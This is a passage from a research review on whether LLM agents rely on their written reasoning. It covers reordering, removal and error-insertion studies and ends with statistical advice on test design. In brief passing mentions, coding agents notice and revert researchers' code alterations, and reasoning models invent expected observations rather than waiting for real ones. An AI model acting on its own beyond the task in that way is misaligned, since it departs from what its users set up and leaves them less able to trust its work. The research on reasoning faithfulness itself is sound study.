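Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has the feature under test and 0 if it doesn't, β is the effect of that feature, and γᵢ is the effect of being in position *i*. As an invented example, suppose there are two tools, with γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0. If neither tool has the feature, the agent picks the first one 88% of the time. If only the second tool has the feature, and β = 3, the agent picks the first one 27% of the time. The effect of position is the same in both cases, but in the second case the effect of the feature outweighs it.

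When the tools differed only in their names, models often picked whichever came first, and in some comparisons position completely determined Qwen3.7-Plus's choice. But when a request required copying a second person on an email, and only one tool had a field for this, all five models picked that tool even when it came second. Li and colleagues also cite evidence of strong position biases in AI shopping agents.

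An agent that has just found an apple it needs is in much the same situation as a model with only one suitable email tool. Taking the apple is the only sensible next command, so the order of the surrounding sentences makes little difference to what the agent does. Choosing which cabinet to open first is more like choosing between identical tools, so order could well affect the agent's route, even if it doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds.

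### Agents with altered questions

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, used a setting closer to the original experiment. They tested ten models on two maths benchmarks and one benchmark of multi-step questions, using both ReAct and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. They edited each question and recorded how often the final answer changed. Two kinds of edit, paraphrasing and substituting synonyms, altered the words that carry the meaning. The other three altered the presentation by reordering parts of the question, changing its formatting or adding irrelevant text.

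Their main measure is the gap between the two groups:

Δ = (average rate of changed answers for paraphrases and synonyms) − (average rate for reordering, formatting and irrelevant text).

They calculated the gap for 68 cells, most of which were combinations of a model, a benchmark and a prompting method. When edits were matched by how much of the text they changed, the gap averaged 19.7 percentage points and was positive in 64 cells. Taken at face value, this means agents are much less sensitive to a question's presentation than to its wording, even though they need the question to answer. The figure pools reordering with the other two presentation edits, so it doesn't show how much reordering matters by itself.

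The size of the gap is also doubtful, based on several of the study's own checks. A Qwen model wrote the edits and judged the answers, and the gap fell to 11.1 points without the Qwen agents. A judge from another model family agreed only moderately with the Qwen judge, and on the sample it judged, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells. When a model from another family wrote the edits, the large gaps appeared mostly in different cells.

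Zhang and Guo also used a bootstrap that treats the ten models as the independent units, since cells from the same model aren't independent. They found no significant link between the size of the gap and the type of benchmark, the agent's accuracy or the use of ReAct. In an eleventh model, held back as a test, the gap averaged only 1.1 points in the four cells where they expected it to be positive. A separate breakdown of 28 of the original cells lists only 14 as positive, which is hard to reconcile with 64 of 68 being positive overall. The study therefore weakly supports the idea that agents tolerate changes in presentation, and gives almost no support for a particular size of gap.

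A smaller study found large effects from reordering facts, but only in some models. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science and maths problems, each in its original form and in several altered forms. Reordering independent facts lowered the average score by 0.171 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.270 for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-30B's scores changed by less than 0.05 on average across all the alterations. The paper calls the models agents, but they only answered problems, with no tools or environment to explore.

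The score in this study measures how similar an answer's text is to a reference solution, with 1 as a perfect match, rather than whether the answer is correct. A model could solve a reordered problem correctly and still lose points for explaining it in different words. Each model also attempted each version only once, with some randomness in its output and a limit of 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b tend to reason at length, so the limit may have cut off some of their answers and caused part of their losses.

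### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the fragility assumed in the argument may come from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve differently worded prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, which look for an answer in a fixed format or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. They also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

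On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with the automatic scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between templates in their rankings of the four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the automatic method could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's, so the problem was rigid scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

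Hua and colleagues changed the wording and format of prompts, not their order, so their result doesn't show that order effects are artefacts. Rigid scoring also can't explain why an agent prefers the first of two identical tools, since nobody has to interpret the answer. But the result weakens the general claim that models react to every trivial change. If much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring, an unchanged success rate is less surprising and is weaker evidence about whether the agent used the text.

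AlfWorld's scoring is also rigid, as GPT-4o's score of zero in the reordering study showed. But the game's parser, unlike a badly designed answer checker, is part of the task, so an agent that words its commands wrongly has failed the task.

### What an average can hide

GPT-3.5-Turbo's stable score under Order could hide changes that cancel out, as happened with Gemma-2. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions under all twelve templates. For 14% of the questions, the answer switched between correct and incorrect at least once, although the model's overall accuracy stayed within about half a point of 90%. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, 48% switched at least once. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes, though disagreement among the annotators may account for a few.

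If reordering the thoughts flipped the outcome of 14% of the AlfWorld tasks, about 19 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 134 results would change. If ten of those changed from failure to success and nine from success to failure, the number of successes would rise by one, as it did in the reordering study.

Work on coding agents shows that such effects can be uneven and take many runs to detect. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote software projects without changing what the programs did. Some changes altered order, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement, while others renamed variables or added code that did nothing. Agents then had to fix a reported bug. They tested four models with two agent programs on 54 bugs, running each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten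 versions.

The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Three bugs accounted for about two-thirds of the largest fall, and on a few bugs the agents did much better with the rewritten code. Even with 20 runs per condition, chance could plausibly explain a change of less than about 25 points on a single bug.

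These agents had to read the code to repair it, so the ten combinations without a significant fall are further cases in which altering a text that agents used had little effect on success. The alterations sometimes had other effects. On one of the benchmarks, the cost of successful runs rose in all eight combinations, by up to 23%. In some runs, an agent noticed that someone had altered the code and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. Judged by success rate alone, such an agent would seem not to have reacted to the changes.

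A model's sensitivity in one setting was also a poor guide to its sensitivity in another. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust of the four models with one agent program, losing 0.2 points, and the least robust with the other, losing 5.2. If changing only the surrounding program can change a model's robustness this much, we can't use its reaction to shuffled premises in a logic problem to predict how it should react to two swapped sentences in a household exemplar.

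### When fragility has nothing to do with the reasoning

The argument from fragility also assumes that models are sensitive only to text they use. If odd text anywhere in a prompt can disrupt an agent's performance, even when the agent doesn't follow the reasoning in that text, then an unchanged result becomes less likely under all three hypotheses. If the chance falls in the same proportion for each, from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 to about 0.53, 0.50 and 0.17, the probability of disuse after an unchanged result is 0.36, the same as without any fragility. Sensitivity elsewhere makes indifference more telling only if it is specific to text whose content the model uses.

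Some evidence of fragility isn't specific in this way. In one of the coding runs, Claude Opus 4.5 searched a project for a keyword from the bug report and was distracted by several lines that the researchers had planted. The lines did nothing in the program and contained no information about the bug. If reordered thoughts distracted a ReAct agent in a similar way, a fall in its success rate wouldn't show that it had been following the reasoning.

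## What do other tests show about whether agents use their reasoning?

In other tests, some agents fail almost completely without their earlier reasoning, others do about as well without it, and a few do better.

Instead of reordering a trace, a researcher can remove it, replace its content, cut it short or insert an error. The last two tests date back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), which applied them to question-answering models. In the truncation test, called early answering, a model has to answer after only part of its reasoning.

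| Test | What it changes | A change in the result suggests that | No change could mean that | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The trace, or an old part of it, disappears | The agent relied on having the trace | The agent ignored it, or got the same information elsewhere | It also changes the length and format of the prompt |
| Replacement | Other text takes the trace's place | The content mattered | The content was unused or redundant | The new text may do harm of its own |
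| Truncation | The model has to answer partway through | The later steps contributed | The model had already settled on an answer, or could finish unaided | Models rarely have to answer midway in ordinary use |
| Error insertion | One step becomes false | The model followed the error | The model ignored the step, or noticed the error and repaired it | The error may be too odd to believe, or irrelevant to the answer |

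As with reordering, a change is easier to interpret than no change. Most of the evidence on agents comes from removal.

### Acting with and without thoughts

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran ReAct agents with and without thoughts on AlfWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They used two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The table shows the percentage of 55 tasks completed, first with thoughts and then without.

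| Model | AlfWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 → 76.4 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 27.3 → 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 → 80.0 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 43.6 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1 → 94.5 | 76.4 → 89.1 | 30.9 → 43.6 |

Removing the thoughts hurt both ordinary models on AlfWorld and helped three of the four models on WebShop. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents need explicit reasoning for tasks with sub-goals to plan and changes to track, and that it hurts performance on simpler ones. That seems plausible, but the evidence is weak. Claude 3.5 completed six fewer AlfWorld tasks without the thoughts. If we treat the two runs as independent, Claude 3.5's gain on WebShop is the only one of the twelve differences larger than twice its standard error. One such result in twelve could easily be due to chance.

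The results for the reasoning models are harder to interpret, because removing the ReAct thoughts probably didn't stop them from reasoning. Both models write their own reasoning before they reply, whether or not the prompt asks for a thought. A stable score could therefore mean only that the agent didn't need the ReAct thoughts in addition to that reasoning.

The reasoning models also sometimes relied too much on their reasoning. They planned several actions ahead, predicted what the environment would return, and continued without getting the real observations. In these cases, the reasoning strongly influenced the models' actions but made their performance worse.

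Removing the exemplars hurt performance on AlfWorld far more than removing the thoughts. Without solved tasks in the prompt, GPT-4o fell from 89.1% to 5.5%, Llama from 83.6% to 10.9% and Claude 3.5 from 94.5% to 60.0%, while the reasoning models lost 18 to 20 points. This fits Bhambri and colleagues' emphasis on exemplars, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agents learn the wording of commands from the solved tasks.

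A larger removal test found a clearer benefit from thoughts. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), an agent system solved 57.5% of 400 visual puzzles with a private scratchpad for thinking and about 6 percentage points fewer without it. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. But removing the scratchpad can't show whether its content helped or the model just benefited from writing more tokens before it answered. Replacing the content would help separate the two, as the placebo thoughts did for Claude 3 Opus in the ReAct study.

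### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

Many current agents write reasoning before each tool call, such as a search or a file edit. The program running the agent can send this reasoning back to the model at later steps, or drop it and send only the calls and their results. Comparing the agent's performance with and without the earlier reasoning is a removal test on the generated trace.

The AI company MiniMax (2025) measured the difference for its M2 model on five benchmarks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives one comparison for GPT-5. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight open-weight models on 200 or 794 tasks from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, and ran each condition three times. The tasks had several turns, each starting with a new user request. The researchers dropped the reasoning from earlier turns but always kept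 it for the current turn.

| Agent | Tasks | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2 | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5 | τ-Bench Retail (customer service) | 78.2 | 73.9 |
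| Baichuan-M2-32B | BFCL | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | BFCL | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | BFCL | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | BFCL | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | BFCL | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | BFCL | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Size doesn't explain these differences. Of the three models with 32 billion parameters, Baichuan lost 51.3 points and the other two hardly changed.

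Baichuan clearly relied on its earlier reasoning in some way, but perhaps not on the plans and facts in it. In one task, it made four tool calls and finished correctly when its reasoning was kept, but stopped after one call when the reasoning was dropped. A model that had lost a few facts would probably still solve some easy tasks, yet Baichuan succeeded in only 3 of 573 sessions. The altered history may have looked so unfamiliar that the model stopped working properly. Li and colleagues didn't test placebo reasoning, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

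Training may have a similar effect on M2. MiniMax attributes the benefit of earlier reasoning to the plans, hypotheses and intermediate conclusions it carries forward. But M2 was trained on examples in which reasoning alternates with actions and observations (MiniMax, 2026), so some of the loss from removing earlier reasoning could come from giving the model a kind of history it rarely saw in training. GPT-5's figures don't isolate the effect of passing back the reasoning, because OpenAI also changed the programming interface.

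Li and colleagues deleted different amounts of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning, from none to all, and its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%. They point out that the model may have worked out the missing steps again or may never have used them, and that success rates don't show which.

Li and colleagues therefore looked at the tool calls. On one task, Qwen3-8B made 6 calls with its reasoning kept and 410 with it dropped, and succeeded both times. On another task, it needed only one extra call. They interpret the 410 calls as the model re-deriving the reasoning it had lost, but it could also have been in a long loop that happened to end in success. Either way, dropping the reasoning probably affected what the agent did, even though its success rate barely changed.

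R1-Distill-14B shows the same problem on a larger scale. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns, its success rate rose from 0.9% to 3.1%, but the share of sessions in which it repeated a call exactly rose from 16.8% to 66.4%. In one session it issued the same command 418 times.

Results can conflict even for a single model. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved the multi-turn BFCL scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 points. Li and colleagues estimated a loss of 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B, with an interval from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 2.2.

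The two teams built their prompts differently, which could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues also put the whole history, including the reasoning, into a single user message instead of the usual sequence of messages. This lowered the models' scores by about 6 to 8 points, more than deleting the reasoning did.

Results from other settings are similarly mixed. In *DeepTool* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning helped a tool-using agent on all seven benchmarks. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found the opposite on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks, where deleting all earlier reasoning raised the overall score by 9.1 points to 71.8. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning in open-ended conversations lowered three of four outcome measures, including average donations in a persuasion task.

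Removing an agent's reasoning sometimes does no harm, and redundancy may explain some of these cases. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that software-engineering agents generally remained effective when researchers deleted their reasoning, but not when they deleted individual tokens from tool output. Tool output contains the code and error messages, so an agent can reread them and form a new plan. It can't recover a missing error message from its reasoning unless it copied the message there.

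### Reversing a step in an agent's reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, used error insertion to test whether an agent's answers depend on its reasoning. A GPT-4o agent answered a question with a written trace. Khanzadeh then replaced the first step with one that contradicted it and had the agent write the remaining steps and the answer again. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity *S* of the original answer *a* and the new answer *a*\* from 0 to 1. The sensitivity score is

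φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*).

If the two answers have a similarity of 0.97, the score is 0.03, which means the reversed step barely changed the answer. Khanzadeh counts a case as a violation when the answers are very similar despite a substantial contradiction in the reasoning.

| Type of question | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
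| Mathematics and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

In one example, the altered first step was a denial that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater", and that the agent's answers come from knowledge stored during training.

The results do not support so strong a conclusion. Khanzadeh also observes that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and went back to its original view, which means it had read the altered step and responded to it. We would not want the agent to deny climate change because of one false sentence, and an agent that refuses may still use its reasoning when the reasoning is sound.

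The numbers are also uncertain. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions but reports 30 audited traces, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. Rates of 92%, 96% and 20% can't all come from 30 traces because, even with rounding, they would need at least 40. Although Khanzadeh calls the system an agent, it only answered questions. It had no game or website to respond to its actions, so the results are weak evidence about how agents choose the next command in AlfWorld.

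GPT-4o can recall that humans cause global warming without reasoning about it, but it usually has to calculate the answer to an unfamiliar sum. An agent looking for an apple differs from both cases because it has to find out from the game where the apple is.

### Recovery from damaged reasoning

Reasoning models often reach the right answer even after their traces have been altered. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine open-weight models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. The alterations included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and a wrong next step. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and the researchers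 counted it as robust if most of its answers were correct.

In most cases, the models were almost perfectly robust. Larger models generally recovered more often than smaller ones, and damage near the start did more harm. The test included only problems that all nine models could solve, so the results don't show how well the models recover on problems near the limit of their ability.

One model was working on a problem about a two-digit number when the researchers inserted a passage about the American Civil War. The model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and went back to the problem. Sentences expressing doubt became more frequent after such insertions, then returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences.

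The damage clearly affected what the models wrote, and they recovered by doing more work. Their reasoning became 53% to 665% longer after the Wikipedia paragraph, depending on the model. After a wrong step, it became 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models and about 390% longer for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A model that ignored its trace would have no reason to comment on the interruption or do extra work because of it.

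Adding a single word could also affect whether models recovered. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues sometimes added "Wait" right after the alteration. When the alteration was the start of an unrelated line of reasoning, inserted near the beginning of the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which a model was robust by 20.5 percentage points on average. Since one word in the trace can have such a large effect, the trace is unlikely to be irrelevant to the answer.

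Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy most consistently of all the alterations, even though it kept the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase everything up to the interruption, which removed many expressions of doubt. The original models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their next sentences, compared with 15.3% in ordinary traces. Seven of the nine models also wrote less. So a model's answers can depend on the style of its reasoning as well as the argument.

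An agent might recover in the same way, for example by noticing an out-of-place thought and checking the room again. This would be visible in its extra thoughts or commands, but not in its success rate.

### Harder tasks and the spread of errors

Models follow damaged reasoning more often on tasks that are difficult for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from the error. The changes included altering a number, confidently asserting a wrong answer and ruling out the right one.

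The table shows the percentage of continuations in which the error led to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on benchmarks where they were less accurate. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, was much less likely to follow errors.

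The GSM8K errors were altered numbers and the others were false statements, so Jia and Mu ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type. False statements in Gemma's GSM8K reasoning led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. But false statements in the multistep arithmetic task led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time, so the type of error made a difference of about 46 percentage points there.

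Automatic labelling also overstated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under automatic labelling. The same annotators found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the ranking of the benchmarks didn't change.

Jia and Mu describe the reasoning on easy tasks as decorative, because models usually reach the right answer despite the error. It is hard to tell whether the models ignored the false step or silently corrected it. Jia and Mu had another model label the continuations in which the error did not spread as either bypasses or corrections. The share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave it. Human annotators agreed most with the labels from the instructions that produced the 89.2% figure, which supports the idea that models seldom mention the error. But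 a model can take account of a false step without mentioning it, especially if the steps before it are still correct.

### Where these results fit the disuse explanation

The idea that an order-invariant agent doesn't use its reasoning is most plausible for tasks the model could do without the trace. GPT-4o answering questions about well-known facts is a good candidate, and Gemma solving school arithmetic may be another. Qwen3 might also not use its earlier reasoning in tool-calling tasks, but Liu and colleagues found that this reasoning helped, and judging by its call records, Qwen3-8B seems to have done extra work when the reasoning was missing.

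It is much less plausible that MiniMax-M2 in customer service, Baichuan in tool calling or Gemma in multistep arithmetic don't use their traces, because these models depended on them, for whatever reason. If reordering the traces left their success rates unchanged, it would be wrong to conclude that the models weren't using them. None of these studies reordered the traces, so we don't know whether success rates would stay the same.

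For AlfWorld, the closest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, the two ordinary models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Both did worse without thoughts, as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Instruct did in the reordering study. This is weak evidence that agents use their reasoning.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is still the AlfWorld agent most likely to ignore its thoughts, but Jia and Mu's results give some reason to doubt that it does. It failed most of the tasks, which suggests that AlfWorld was hard for it, and models tend to follow their written reasoning more closely on hard tasks. If that pattern holds for agents, the trace GPT-3.5-Turbo generated, which the Order edit did not change, probably influenced its commands.

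## How should a reordering test be designed so that a null result means something?

A null result is informative only if the test would probably have shown a difference had the agent been using the order of its reasoning. The ReAct experiment may not have met this condition, because it moved few sentences, kept words such as "Now" and "Next", left the generated trace alone, and used too few tasks to detect anything but a large effect. A better test would mostly fix these problems, though some of the fixes are expensive.

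### Choosing the trace and the claim

The experimenter first has to choose whether to reorder the demonstrated trace or the generated one. The demonstrated trace is easier to reorder because it is the same text for every task. The experimenter can also reorder the generated trace, because the program that runs the agent resends the whole prompt at every step. The program can rearrange the sentences of each new thought before adding it to the history, so that the agent reads its own reasoning out of order when it picks its next command.

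A reordering test can directly test whether an agent uses the order of its thoughts. The broader claim that the agent doesn't use its thoughts at all also needs evidence about their content, so the experiment should include conditions that replace the thoughts with placebos and conditions that remove them. The experimenter should write down in advance which results would count against the claim being tested, so that nobody can explain them away.

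### What to reorder

The result of a reordering test depends heavily on the size of the pieces being shuffled. On AIME, shuffling whole lines hardly affected the three models that Chen and colleagues tested, but shuffling individual tokens cut OLMo's score from 78.0% to 1.3%, GPT-OSS's from 91.3% to 3.3% and DeepSeek's from 88.7% to 16.3%. Shuffling tokens breaks up words and numbers, so it destroys content as well as order. Whole sentences or steps are safer units because each keeps its meaning when it moves.

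ReAct thoughts are hard to reorder because most have only one to three sentences, and a sentence moved into another thought may come before the observation it depends on. The merged prompt that Bhambri and colleagues used would work better because it has six sentences of planning in a single thought before the first command. An experimenter could shuffle all six without moving any past an action.

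Order words need a separate comparison. Four versions of the same thought would do it:

| | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Order words kept | "Now I find an apple. Next, I need to take the apple." | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple." |
| Order words removed | "I find an apple. I need to take the apple." | "I need to take the apple. I find an apple." |

If reversal lowers success only in the second row, the agent was probably recovering the order from "Now" and "Next". The bottom right version differs from the top left one by two edits, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reversal. All four versions repeat "the apple" because "it" would have nothing to refer to in the reversed order, and changing the wording only in the reversed versions would introduce another difference.

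### Measuring the disturbance with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. Take every pair of steps and check whether the two steps are still in their original order. With *C* pairs in the original order, *D* pairs in the opposite order and *t* steps,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*t*(*t* − 1)/2].

The value is 1 for the original order, −1 for a full reversal and 0 on average for a random order.

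Suppose a plan has four steps: find the apple, take it, go to the side table, put it down. Four steps make six pairs. If the new order is take, find, put down, go, then two pairs have swapped (find and take, go and put down) and four haven't, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. If the new order is go, find, put down, take, three pairs have swapped, so τ = 0.

Yu and colleagues accepted only shuffles with τ of 0.3 or less, so they would have rejected the first of these orders and accepted the second. They also left out traces with fewer than four steps, which have few possible orders.

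By this standard, the Order edit was mild. The usual apple exemplar has eight sentences of reasoning, which make 28 pairs. The edit swapped three pairs, one in the search thought and one in each of the last two thoughts, so τ = (25 − 3)/28 ≈ 0.79 for the whole trace, although τ was −1 within each of the last two thoughts.

Tau weights all pairs equally, so swapping two places to search counts as much as swapping "find" and "take", although only the second swap breaks a dependency. It would therefore help to report how many swapped pairs contain a step that depends on the other.

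A reordering test should use several shuffles, since any one order may happen to be harmless or unusually confusing. With a demonstrated trace, it is easy to overlook that using the same reordered exemplars for every task tests only one order, however many tasks there are. Spreading perhaps ten orders evenly over the tasks would show how much the result depends on the particular shuffle.

The analysis has to allow for this structure, because results from the same task or the same shuffle aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and, for a similar reason, resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Another option is a statistical model with separate terms for tasks, shuffles and runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe models of this general type for AI benchmarks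 in a report for NIST, the US standards agency.

### Four controls

The first control is to run the unchanged prompt again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. Success rates differed between identical runs by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't fix this. At that setting, one agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. A three-point change after reordering that agent's prompt would be weak evidence that order matters.

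Removing the trace shows whether the agent's performance depends on it. If the agent does equally well without the trace, its success rate is little evidence of how it uses the trace.

Replacing the thoughts with placebo text separates the effect of their content from the effect of having any text there. The placebo should match the real thoughts in number and rough length, and trying several wordings helps in case one does harm. Removing the thoughts can't replace this control. On the CodeElo programming problems, DeepSeek scored 0% without a trace, 20.6% when Chen and colleagues replaced every word with a randomly drawn one, and 61.0% when they shuffled the lines of the real trace. Comparing the shuffled trace only with no trace would attribute to its content about 20 points that meaningless text also produced.

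The last control is a task where order must matter, such as a game in which a door opens only after the agent presses four coloured buttons in the right order. The order is the same in every episode, and only the trace should reveal it. Shuffling the steps of the trace should then make the agent fail. If the agent still opens the door, it is getting the order from somewhere else, such as the demonstrated commands. If it fails, a null result on household chores becomes more credible, because the same edit has affected the same agent on another task.

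Reruns check whether the test detects an effect that isn't there, and tasks with a known effect check whether it misses one that is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on an earlier method that combined both checks with equivalence margins fixed in advance.

### Reading the output and limiting re-derivation

The experimenter should save the generated thoughts and calculate tau for them too, to check whether the new order carried over from the exemplars.

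Comparing whole episodes can reveal effects that can't be seen in the final result or the first action alone. In *AgentDiff*, another version of their paper on altered questions, Zhang and Guo (2026) aligned the agent's steps before and after each edit. Paraphrases and synonyms left the first action stable, but from the second step on, the agent's thoughts were 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to the original ones, on the paper's similarity measure, than they were after changes in presentation.

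Limiting re-derivation requires a different kind of trial. Chen and colleagues made their models answer immediately. With an agent, the experimenter can stop an episode just before a decision, supply the history with the trace either intact or reordered, and accept only a command as the next line, so the agent cannot write a new thought first. Recording the probability of the right command gives a finer measure than recording success or failure. For a reasoning model, the experimenter would also have to switch off the reasoning it does before replying, which some models may not allow.

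Full episodes are still needed to find out what the agent normally does with a reordered trace, and the experimenter should count the thoughts and commands in them as well as the successes.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no difference"

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may be equally compatible with a large effect, as the ReAct study illustrates.

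If an agent succeeds about half the time and runs *n* tasks with each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √(0.5/*n*). With 60 tasks per prompt, that is 9.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 18 points each way (1.96 standard errors). An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or nearly 26 points. With 134 tasks per prompt, the interval extends about 12 points each way and the required effect is about 17 points.

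If reordering really lowered Claude 3 Opus's success rate by 15 points, the experiment would more likely than not have found no significant difference. Even the 13-point benefit Opus got from having thoughts at all was too small to detect reliably.

The published confidence intervals don't make this clear, because they fit a sample of 100 tasks instead of 134 or 60. For a success rate *p*, the usual 95% interval has a half-width of *h* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which rearranges to

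*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*².

For GPT-3.5-Instruct under Order, *p* is 0.425 and the interval runs from 32.8% to 52.2%, so the half-width *h* is 0.097 and the implied sample size *n* is 99.8. The implied sample size is about 101 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and exactly 100 for Opus. The intervals are therefore too wide for the GPT-3.5 models and too narrow for Opus. The WebShop intervals also fit a sample of 100, although the models attempted 500 or 50 tasks.

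Those intervals are also for single scores, but the question is about the difference between two scores. The table below gives approximate intervals for that difference, calculated from the number of tasks completed. The calculation treats the two runs as independent because the paper reports only success rates.

| Model | Change under Order (points) | 95% interval | Smallest margin the data support |
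|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.7 | −10.0 to +11.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | −8.2 | −20.1 to +3.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | +3.3 | −12.8 to +19.4 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −6.7 | −24.5 to +11.1 | 21.6 |

None of the four changes is significant, but all four intervals include a loss of ten points. The last column comes from an equivalence test.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a margin δ chosen by the experimenter. Lakens's primer *Equivalence Tests* (2017) describes the standard version, which uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the observed difference is surprisingly high if the true difference is −δ, and the other whether it is surprisingly low if the true difference is +δ. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the experimenter can claim that the true difference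 is smaller than δ in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

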